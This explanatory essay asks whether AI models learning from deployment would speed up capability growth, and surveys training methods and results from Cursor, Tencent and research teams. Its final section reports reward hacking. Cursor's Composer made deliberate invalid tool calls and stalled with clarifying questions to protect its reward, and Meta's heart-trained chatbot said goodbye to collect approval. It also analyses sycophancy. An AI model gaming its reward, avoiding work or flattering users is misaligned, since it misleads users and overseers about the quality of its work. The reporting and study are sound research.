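# Learning from deployment and its effect on forecasts of AI capability growth

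## How models are trained today and what learning from use would change

Deployment learning means changing an AI model's weights based on what happened when people used the model for real work. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it responds to an input. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have mostly set the weights before release and left them unchanged afterwards, and most forecasts of AI progress assume they will continue to do so. If models instead improved mainly through the work they do, the pace of progress would depend on how many people use them, what developers can learn from that use, and how soon they update the weights to reflect it.

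### From raw text to a released model

A new network starts with random weights. In pretraining, the developer has it predict each next token (a word or part of one) in a vast amount of text, adjusting the weights a little as it goes. This gives the model broad knowledge, and post-training then shapes how the model uses it. Part of post-training uses people's ratings of the model's answers. A growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader or an automatic test scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

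Somebody has to build the environments for those attempts, such as a piece of software with its tests, a mock website or a spreadsheet. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that make them to teach models to navigate a browser or write financial models in Excel. Post-training can improve models a great deal. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, so post-training and reinforcement learning alone drove 18 months of gains.

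AI models usually stop learning before they are released. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights stay fixed after the freeze, safety testers examine the same model that users later get. The developer may collect feedback and train a new version on it, but until that version is released, the model can keep making the same mistake no matter how often a programmer corrects it.

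Developers also have technical reasons for the freeze. Training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old data with the new reduces forgetting, as does training a small set of extra weights (an adapter) on top of a frozen model, though adapters suit modest adjustments better than large new skills. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the newsletter Transformer, also points out that a model that updated on every user's approval would be easy to corrupt.

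Forecasts about such models cover either timelines, meaning when a capability arrives, or takeoff, meaning how fast capability grows afterwards. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and even odds that by 2032 it could learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is about takeoff. It forecasts that scaling will continue until AI matches humans at AI research, followed by a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software without needing more chips. Only after that would AI become expert in thousands of occupations, by learning from data specific to each.

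Learning from use could change the dates in a forecast or the order of events. Dates could move earlier if learning on the job is itself the missing capability. As for the order, Forethought puts most learning from the wider economy at the end, but anyone who expects models to improve mainly through deployment has to put it at the beginning.

### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) make the most general case for learning from experience. They argue that a model cannot get far beyond human ability by imitating people, and that the useful human data in mathematics, coding and science is nearly used up. They want data that improves as the model does, and they think the model can get it by interacting with its environment. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started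 from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also want to train agents on "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor or resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. Human raters who judge a plan before it is carried out cannot reward a strategy whose value they don't recognize. Agents would pursue goals like these over months or years, instead of in short chats where nothing carries over from one to the next.

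All this supports learning from experience more strongly than learning from deployment. AlphaProof's hundred million proofs needed no users, and a proof checker can run as fast as the available chips allow. The tutor and the health assistant do need users, but the essay only sketches them and reports no results. Silver and Sutton also concede that learning from the physical world is limited by how long real events take. A drug trial cannot finish overnight, and they suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement. A reader could accept nearly everything in the essay and still expect developers to get most of their training experience from simulators.

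In a 2025 essay, Patel argued that deployed models lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting skills and knowledge after the main training has ended. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated the models five out of ten at such jobs. The bigger problem was that they never got better. The human editors of Patel's podcast had become very good by noticing small things over months. A model could improve within a session, making useful suggestions after Patel had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models would do many subtasks passably but few whole jobs.

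*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Patel's August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, uses an analogy about learning the saxophone. A student who has never played tries the instrument once and writes down what she learned. The next beginner reads the notes, tries, and adds to them, and so on down a line of students. Patel argues that however long the line, no text the students could write together would let the next one play well at the first attempt, and that at some point the experience has to go into the brain.

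The example works well for skills that are hard to write down, but it doesn't show how many office jobs consist of such skills, and a language model reading notes is hardly a beginner. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the 2025 essay, agreed that learning on the job is very useful but thought Patel had mistaken a difference of degree for one of kind. Greenblatt thought reinforcement learning could work much as people learn, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, but that models were worse at judging their own work reliably and at learning a skill from little data (sample efficiency). Greenblatt added that for many useful tasks, including autonomous software engineering, something other than learning on the job was holding models back.

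### The reply: notes, long contexts and frequent releases

Others doubt that the weights need to change. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* (January 2026) that most people give a model very little information. Given extensive documents about the job and its standards, he said, a capable model would have "the appearance of learning fast" without any change to its weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued similarly on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that a new programmer may need six months to learn a codebase, whereas a model can read it into its context window, the text it can take in at once. Amodei thought that existing training plus this kind of reading might be enough for AI to transform the economy, though he also thought continual learning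 had a good chance of being solved within a year or two. Patel answered that code is a special case, since a codebase is a written record of the work and few other jobs have one.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how the substitute would work. After each task, the model writes short memories, which stay in its context permanently, and detailed documentation, which it can look up later. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens and a task takes up half of it. At ten tasks a day and a thousand tokens of new memories per task, the memories would fill the other half in 50 days (500,000 ÷ 10,000). By about then, a new model would arrive, inherit the notes, compress them and continue the process. According to the essay, the notes supply information, but general ability improves only with the next model.

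How much work experience fits in a context window depends on how much of the job can be recorded as text. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots (two images a second at 250 tokens each), and that eight months would take ten billion. If text and audio are enough, some 40 million tokens might cover several months. Epoch AI also warns that models can lose track of information well before the window is full, and that very long contexts are expensive to serve.

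Practice so far has followed Lambert's order. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, from September 2026, counted more than 20 start-ups whose business depends on systems that improve with use, and judged that memories and revised instructions were already arriving while routine weight updates remained the harder step. But the reply combines notes and frequent releases, which have opposite implications for forecasts. Notes that stay with one customer don't improve the model everyone else uses, while frequent releases do connect use to capability if developers train them partly on what users did. So even if Lambert is right about what a job requires, the number of users could still matter a great deal.

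### Five practices that pass for the same thing

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "learning from deployment" for any of the following.

| Practice | What changes | Who benefits | What it takes to get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes kept in context | The text the model reads; no weights | Whoever holds the notes | Longer contexts, better note-taking |
| Per-customer learning | One customer's version of the weights | That customer | More work from that customer |
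| Pooled learning | The shared weights | Every user | More use, by anyone |
| Building tests and training environments from logs | Nothing, for a test; the shared weights, once a model practises in the environment | Every user | Enough logs to reproduce the task, then computation |
| Paying people for demonstrations | The shared weights | Every user | Money and willing experts |

Only pooled learning, which puts lessons from many users into one shared model, ties that model's ability directly to the size of its user base. Some companies already train on live use in this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that a developer can delete a harmful document from a model's notes, but that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from the weights after either kind of weight learning.

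The newsletter Import AI reports that the start-up Noeri has raised $110 million on a plan to build many specialised models, each drawing on one organisation's proprietary data. Serving such models is cheap only when thousands of requests run against the same weights at once. The 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that one large model needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run efficiently, and suggests that a person with a private set of weights might need a hundred times as much computation. Large firms could afford this, but most individuals could not. The essay only briefly discusses how to get from private versions to a shared one. It grants that this step may be technically harder but predicts that it too will be solved. That prediction matters because learning separately for each customer does not by itself improve the shared model.

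Logs can also feed training indirectly. A failure in use can become a regression test, which checks that a later version does not repeat it, or the template for an environment where the model practises. Users supply the task for such an environment, but the developer generates the attempts and scores on its own machines. Once the environment reproduces the task well enough, the model can keep practising with more computation and no further users. Demonstrations need no users at any stage, so a developer with money but no customers could pay for them. Forethought cites OpenAI's "Project Mercury", which reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples.

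Two cases don't fit neatly into these categories. The first is a developer training a model on sessions in which its own engineers and researchers used it. This is deployment learning, because the work is real and the weights change, and it is pooled if the result goes into the public model. Yet the supply of data depends on the developer's staff, not on its market share. Forethought relies on this source when it argues that AI companies have full access to AI research as a workplace, and so can study where a model fails there and build remedies. A company could learn a lot about AI research this way without selling anything, but it would learn little about other work, such as handling insurance claims. The case also weakens one of Patel's arguments. Anthropic used its Mythos model in-house from February 2026 and released it in June, and Patel says that under continual learning such a gap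 means giving up four months of deployment learning. But a developer could still learn from its staff's sessions during those months, so it would give up only what it could have learned from outside users.

In the other case, a developer selects some users' chats every few months and trains the next version on them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would not call this continual learning, since the model never changes while users are talking to it. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher who appeared alongside Lambert on the Lex Fridman Podcast, counts the steps from GPT-5 to 5.1 and 5.2 as a form of it. Raschka's reading is better on the question of whether use alters the shared weights, because this is pooled learning on a slow schedule. *Prosaic Continual Learning* notes that if the gap between releases shrank from 50 days to a day or an hour, this process and continual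 learning would be functionally identical.

An improvement in a new model doesn't show how much training on user chats contributed, because a new release also brings new training environments, new paid data and better algorithms. A gain that would have come without the chats is not evidence that use drives progress. A developer could measure the chats' contribution by training the same model with and without them.

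### The data flywheel in four premises

The data flywheel is a loop in which use produces data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more use. In a 2026 essay, Patel concludes from this that the returns to being ahead will accelerate once deployment becomes part of training. The argument depends on four premises.

1. **Use yields a training signal.** Ordinary work produces evidence about whether the model acted well, reliable enough to train on.
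2. **More use yields more of it.** An additional user still teaches the model something that the existing users have not.
3. **The signal arrives in time.** Two delays have to be short compared with the pace at which models improve by other means: feedback latency, the time between a model's action and a usable signal about whether it was good, and cycle time, the time from collecting experience to serving a model trained on it.
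4. **Better models attract more use.** Customers notice the improvement and bring the model more work, including work it can learn from.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, adoption speeds up progress, and a forecast that ignores adoption would be wrong even if users never switched models. Premise 4 adds a feedback loop in which a lead in capability can help a developer extend that lead. Premise 4 could fail while the others hold. Raschka attributes much of ChatGPT's use to name recognition and something like muscle memory, and a developer whose users stay for such reasons might keep the most data for years without having the best model.

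## How real use is turned into training, and what it has gained

The first of the four premises, that use yields a training signal, looks true in a limited form. In the first half of 2026, four research teams published methods for turning ordinary use, or a stand-in for it, into weight updates, and all four reported improvements. Two tested their models on users of commercial coding products. But the gains are small or narrow, and no team showed that use alone produced a broad rise in general capability.

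Real work is hard to train on because it doesn't come with a score. In a reinforcement learning environment, a test passes or fails, but a user who closes the window may have got what they wanted or given up. The training methods differ mainly in what they treat as evidence of how well the model did: how the user reacts, what the user ends up keeping, what the user writes next, or how the environment responds.

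### Rewards from users' reactions

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents and trains its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the company trains Composer on live sessions. Cursor wants real users because programmers are hard to simulate, although their computers are fairly easy to simulate. Models that simulate users make mistakes, so an agent trained only in simulation has practised under conditions slightly different from real use. Cursor first tried live training on Tab, its autocomplete feature, and then moved it to Composer.

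1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) to users, and software in the editor records how they respond.
2. The company collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. From the rewards it calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, and adjusts them.
4. It runs the updated model through its test suites to check that nothing important has got worse.
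5. If the results are good, it releases the new checkpoint to users and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. This speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. With older data, an update would partly correct habits the model no longer has, and could push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even on-policy rewards are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues needed large batches to see any progress. A product with few users would probably struggle to fill such a batch in five hours.

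Cursor A/B tested Composer 1.5 among people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%.

An A/B test assigns people to versions at random, so the new weights should explain these differences if the samples were large enough. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. They also don't say how many five-hour training cycles separated the two versions, which matters more for a forecast. Up to 144 cycles fit in a month. Composer would be improving very quickly if one cycle raised the persistence of edits by 2.28%, but if that gain took a hundred cycles, live training would be closer to useful maintenance.

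The measures are also close to the training signal. Cursor builds its rewards from users' responses and partly from the model's edits, so better figures for edits and complaints show that training improved roughly what Cursor was trying to improve. They don't show that Composer can now solve problems it couldn't solve before. At times, Composer also learned to protect its reward without doing better work. Customers benefit from the lower latency, but it is an improvement in speed rather than capability.

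### The code the user leaves in place

Tencent's method uses no rewards and treats the finished work as the right answer. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, applied it to CodeBuddy, a coding assistant that suggests how to continue a line or block while the programmer types. Whenever CodeBuddy requests a suggestion, the software records the text before and after the cursor. The programmer may accept, change or ignore the suggestion, and the software tracks what appears between those two blocks of text. Once the programmer moves to another file or alters the surrounding text, the software treats whatever is then between the blocks as what the model should have suggested.

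Most of the work goes into cleaning these samples. A programmer may write several blocks of code before leaving the gap, when a useful suggestion would have been one line, so a second language model cuts the text down to what the programmer needed at that moment. Another check removes broken syntax, passwords and malicious code. The team also includes one case where the right suggestion was nothing for every ten real completions, because it found that too many such cases made the model less likely to suggest anything. It reduces the number of trivial samples, such as closing braces, and adds more medium-length blocks, which tend to contain the business logic that the model lacks.

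After that the training is ordinary supervised learning. If $c_1, \dots, c_T$ are the tokens of the cleaned-up code, the model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Echo}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(c_t \mid \text{prefix}, \text{suffix}, c_{<t}),$$

which raises the probability it gives to each token the programmer kept. The model was a small one, with 6.7 billion parameters.

Over five months inside Tencent Cloud, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among external users, it rose from 25.01% to 37.55%, with gains in every programming language the team listed. The external result is good evidence for pooled learning, because what the model learned from one company's programmers also helped people elsewhere.

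It would be a mistake, though, to read the five-month curve as five months of learning from a growing stock of experience. Dong, Liang and colleagues did their main training on a fixed set of 50,000 samples, and they credit the climb to repeated improvements in how they extracted, rewrote, checked and mixed the data. The curve mostly records engineers getting better at reading logs. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, each making an average of 273 requests, or about 2.7 million requests a day, so the 50,000 samples equal less than 2% of one day's traffic. (A separate offline test found that scores rose with more samples.)

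The team also compared Echo only with a version trained on conventional human data. A more informative control would be a version trained on ordinary code from public repositories, cleaned and mixed in the same way. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gain required live users and how much came from better-prepared examples.

The proportion of all code that came from the model rose much less than the acceptance rate, from 35.2% to 38.3%. If the model had made the same number of suggestions, at the same length, and programmers had produced the same amount of code, the higher acceptance rate would have raised that proportion to about 49% (35.2 × 35.7 ÷ 25.7). So the new model probably makes fewer or shorter suggestions and times them better. Learning when not to make a suggestion is valuable in an autocomplete tool, and users are a natural source of that lesson, but it is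 a different skill from writing harder programs.

Dong, Liang and colleagues present the method as a way past the limits of human data, and hypothesise that such experience could eventually contribute more to capability than pretraining does. But the target in Echo is still code that a human wrote or approved. The method adds access to unpublished human work, which could be a very large supply. Silver and Sutton's objection to imitation, that it cannot take a model far beyond the people it copies, would apply to that work too.

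### The user's next message

A conversation often leaves no finished product for a model to copy, though it may include a complaint from the user. Language models are already fairly good at revising an answer when a user objects, but the correction is lost when the conversation ends. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train these corrections into the model's weights by using the model as its own teacher, which they call self-distillation.

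Call the conversation so far $x$, the model's response $y$ and the user's next message $o$. The model first produces $y$ without knowing $o$. Afterwards the trainer puts $o$ into the prompt as a hint about what the user will say, and has the model work out how likely it would now be to write each token of the same response. Write $p_i$ for the model's probabilities for the $i$-th token without the hint, and $q_i$ for its probabilities with the hint. The training signal for the token it actually wrote, $y_i$, is the change in log-probability:

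$$A_i = \log q_i(y_i) - \log p_i(y_i)$$

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. Given the complaint, the model still assigns a high probability to "yes" but a much lower one to the rest of the sentence. Training therefore keeps the answer and discourages the extra words. If the user instead changes the subject, for example from a work email to a multiplication problem, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

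Summed over the response, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i \,\|\, \bar{q}_i\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the bar marks the teacher, which stays fixed during each update. Minimising the sum trains the model to answer from the start as if it already knew the objection. The method needs no human raters and no separate model to assign rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about how users reply, it maximises whatever the user in the conversation privately wants.

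They tested it on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Their main runs used WildFeedback, a subset that keeps the roughly 3% of conversations with signs of feedback. They took 14,000 conversations from this subset, containing about 50,000 follow-ups. They also trained one model on a random sample of the same size. The table gives scores before and after training.

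| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, filtered | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, filtered | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random sample | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
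| Olmo3-7B-SFT, filtered | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, filtered | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers, and IFEval measures how well the model follows explicit instructions. The prompts in Arena-Hard cover mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

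This design isolates the effect of the conversations far better than Echo's does, because training on them is the only difference between each model and its earlier version. It also rules out the explanation that the models were simply copying GPT-4. When the team trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

The gains are mostly in style and following instructions, and knowledge hardly changes. Mathematics and coding improved slightly for two of the models but got slightly worse for Qwen3-4B, and for Qwen3-8B on the random sample. This pattern makes sense because, apart from any facts the user supplies, the method teaches a model to do on the first try what it could already do after a complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when the model can reliably interpret the user's follow-up, which would favour stronger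 models, but they tested no model larger than eight billion parameters.

The team also did not release the improved models to users and collect new conversations. Other companies' models had written the logged answers, so the data was off-policy. To study learning during use, the team relied on simulated users. Qwen3-4B, trained on replies from a simulated user who liked concise and casual answers, beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in over 95% after 200. Another model, Qwen3-8B, both played the user and judged the answers. At best, these results show that a model can quickly learn an individual customer's preferred writing style.

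### How much of a follow-up is worth learning

For pooled learning, a developer has to know which complaints should change the model for everyone. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this problem. In one message, a user might correct a fact, ask for an analogy with a kitchen and request an unrelated poem. The correction should change how the model handles that task for anyone. The analogy suits only some occasions, and the request for a poem has no bearing on the first answer.

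Their system, SLIFT, splits a message into such pieces and gives each one of three labels. A piece is a "Fix" if an answer can't fully satisfy the original request without it, and SLIFT trains these into the model's default behaviour by self-distillation. A piece is a "Spec" if it is optional but compatible with the request. SLIFT uses Specs to train a second set of weights, which determines whether a finished answer needs further refinement. The remaining pieces are "Null" and give the model nothing to imitate.

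Qwen3-8B sorted feedback from real conversations and labelled 19.4% of the pieces Fix, 42.9% Spec and 37.7% Null. By this count, only the Fix pieces, about a fifth of the feedback, support a change for everyone. The exact share depends on a small model's judgement, but Ministral3-14B, from a different developer, produced nearly the same split.

Using 15,000 real interactions, SLIFT raised Ministral3-14B's score by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, while its MMLU-Pro score fell by 0.1. Two research groups using different models have now found that training on users' follow-ups improves a model's ability to follow instructions and please its readers but adds little measurable knowledge. Li and colleagues attribute the flat MMLU-Pro score partly to the conversations, few of which involved that kind of knowledge-heavy reasoning. Conversations with more expert users might teach a model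 more.

They also compared real feedback with simulated feedback. An AI annotator looked for feedback that was relevant, specific and usable as a guide to improvement, and found it in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% of tasks with real ones. Matching the two sets by type of task narrowed the difference only slightly (96.7% against 54.0%). Experiments with simulated users, including the rapid personalisation described above, therefore probably overstate how well the methods they test would work with real users.

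Li and colleagues' own comparison of weight updates with notes used simulated feedback, so the same caution applies. Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 49.2 on new requests. Giving it access to old sessions left the score at about 49, four systems for organising memories lowered it to between 43.0 and 47.5, and SLIFT raised it to 55.9. Self-distillation on whole messages reached only 49.6, so sorting the feedback mattered a great deal. These results favour changing the weights over keeping notes, contrary to what Lambert and Amodei expected, but a frontier model may use notes much better than an eight-billion-parameter one.

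### Lessons from what happened

An agent often gets a response without its user writing anything, such as when a command fails or a page changes. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method built at Microsoft Research for learning from such responses. The method also suits deployment because a developer can usually collect a transcript from a customer's computer but can't keep using that computer for practice.

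The method first turns experience into text. The model reads transcripts of its own attempts one at a time, writes down general lessons and adds them to a running list. It then trains those lessons into the weights. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees the lessons, while the copy in training, the student, does not. The student starts from some point in a recorded attempt and writes its next response, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's:

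$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x, e, y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student's probability distribution, $\pi_{\text{teacher}}$ is the teacher's, $x$ is the recorded attempt up to that point, $e$ is a set of lessons and $y$ is the student's response. The formula closely resembles the self-distillation objective, with written lessons in place of the user's message. The developer then deploys the student, collects new transcripts and repeats the process.

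Dong, Ye and colleagues tried this on two text games after removing the rules from the prompt. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes one box to a target on a six-by-six grid. The models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

On Sokoban, a four-billion-parameter model succeeded in 7.5% of games without help, 18.2% with the lessons in its context, and 21.4% after the lessons were trained into its weights and removed from its context. Full transcripts worked much less well than extracted lessons, with success rates of 10.9% in context and 7.8% after training. On Frozen Lake, the smallest model's success rate rose from 7.3% to 23.8% with its own lessons in context and to 31.1% after training, but training on lessons from a larger model's games raised it only to 22.7%. If models generally gain less from another model's lessons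 than from their own, a developer's stock of old experience could become somewhat less useful when a new model replaces the one that gathered it.

Unlike the self-distillation study of WildChat, this study trained in successive rounds, each using fresh attempts from the improved model. The gains continued from round to round, and by the third the smallest model's responses on Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter. But the study had no users, and much of what the models had to discover was a set of rules that would fit in a short paragraph. Updating the weights worked better than keeping notes in both games, which offers modest support for Patel's side of the saxophone argument. The score on IFEval, which is unrelated to either game, stayed close to where it began, so the model had not forgotten much, but it had not improved at anything else the team measured either.

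### How these gains compare with other training

Cursor trains on live use but attributes its biggest improvement to other methods. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Composer 2 a score of 61.3 on CursorBench, a collection of tasks from coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers, against 44.2 for Composer 1.5. Cursor credits further pretraining, mainly on code, and large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, even though it has strong commercial reasons to advertise its live users. The 17-point gain can't be compared directly with the 2% gain in surviving edits because they are in different units.

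Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, attributes the model's improvement to more training, harder environments and new learning methods, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program but leaves the tests in place, and the model has to rebuild the feature until the tests pass. Cursor also used a method related to self-distillation, with a short written hint in place of a user's complaint. It inserted the hint where the model had made a mistake, then trained the model towards what it would have done with the hint in view.

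Users still influenced this training indirectly. In a talk published as AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson described an outer loop, in which the company uses ratings, comments and A/B tests to find what to fix, and an inner loop, in which the model trains on tasks built for that purpose. He saw the larger opportunity for acceleration in the inner loop. If he is right, more users would help mainly until Cursor knows what its model does badly.

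A newer model makes much heavier use of Cursor's data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI was releasing Grok 4.5, its first model since it acquired Cursor. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, training started with a new pretrained model, which was then trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, followed by reinforcement learning on difficult problems. Cursor says the data captures a wide range of user interactions with codebases and software tools. This is far more data than Echo's 50,000 samples, and it went into a general-purpose model.

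Grok 4.5 could be the first strong example of training on real use raising a model's general capability, but its release can't establish that because the base model, the data and the reinforcement learning all changed together. The Cursor data also let the model learn from existing software, which is different from learning from the results of an agent's work. For the later Grok 4.7, Cursor cites a larger base model than Grok 4.6's and a longer training run on harder tasks.

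Cleaner production tests exist for simpler jobs. *InitGen* (2026) describes a system that suggests questions for people to ask an AI assistant. Its developers added one component at a time and ran a separate A/B test for each. The last component, a "rolling update", raised the click-through rate by 20.1% relative to the version without it. If this component retrains the system on recent behaviour, as its name suggests, then the gain came from fresh usage data alone. But the system's job is to predict what people will click on, so clicks are almost exactly the data it needs, whereas a programmer's decision to keep a piece of code is much weaker evidence that the code is right.

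## How users' feedback can teach the wrong thing

Training on user feedback pushes a model to get more hearts, more thumbs-up ratings and more of its edits kept, and all of these can increase without its work improving. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Cursor and Meta have reported it in live products, and OpenAI had to withdraw a model after a related failure. More of the same feedback would probably not have helped in any of these cases.

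### Why approval and quality come apart

Users often can't tell whether an AI's work is good. Someone who asks a chatbot to book a flight sees its reply but may not see that the booking system returned an error. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give this as one reason feedback misleads. People also like answers that support their views, and some harms appear only after they have rated the conversation.

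Most users give no rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot receive a heart. The hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly. With ten times as many users, Meta might get ten times as many hearts, but they would come from the same unrepresentative moments.

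The model also influences its own ratings, most simply by agreeing with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes this worse. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief.) Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ be the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be a reward learned from people's preferences. Training that seeks reward while keeping the model close to the original leads, in the ideal case, to

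$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\beta(x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes and $Z_\beta(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. When $\beta$ is small, the rate of endorsement changes by about

$$\beta \,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(A, r).$$

Training therefore makes a model endorse a false belief more often if endorsements earn more reward on average than corrections. Suppose the model endorses the belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and each endorsement earns one unit more than any correction. With $\beta = 1$, training raises the endorsement rate to 54%, since $0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7) \approx 0.54$.

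Collecting more ratings wouldn't change that figure. Shapira and colleagues derive the reward from the preferences of the whole population of raters, so there is no sampling error for extra data to remove. If a unit test favoured wrong answers in this way, they would call it faulty, and a developer could correct it. But a reward model that favours agreement may accurately reflect what people like.

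### Reward hacking at Cursor and Meta

Cursor's coding model, Composer, picked up two habits that protected its reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure would not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

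The second habit was harder to spot. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant Composer had an incentive to keep asking no matter how rarely it edited. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. Both fixes corrected how Cursor turned sessions into rewards. More sessions under the old rules would only have reinforced the habits.

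At Meta, the problem was the feedback signal itself. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the real changes in how often replies received hearts. They then trained models with its scores as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested those models on live users.

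| Weight on hearts in training | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye at every turn. It had learned a real pattern in the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

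The reward model had correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but it would be a mistake to treat hearts as a measure of quality. A company that chose among these three models by counting hearts would have picked the one with the lowest helpfulness score. The gain in hearts was small in absolute terms, from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 128.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

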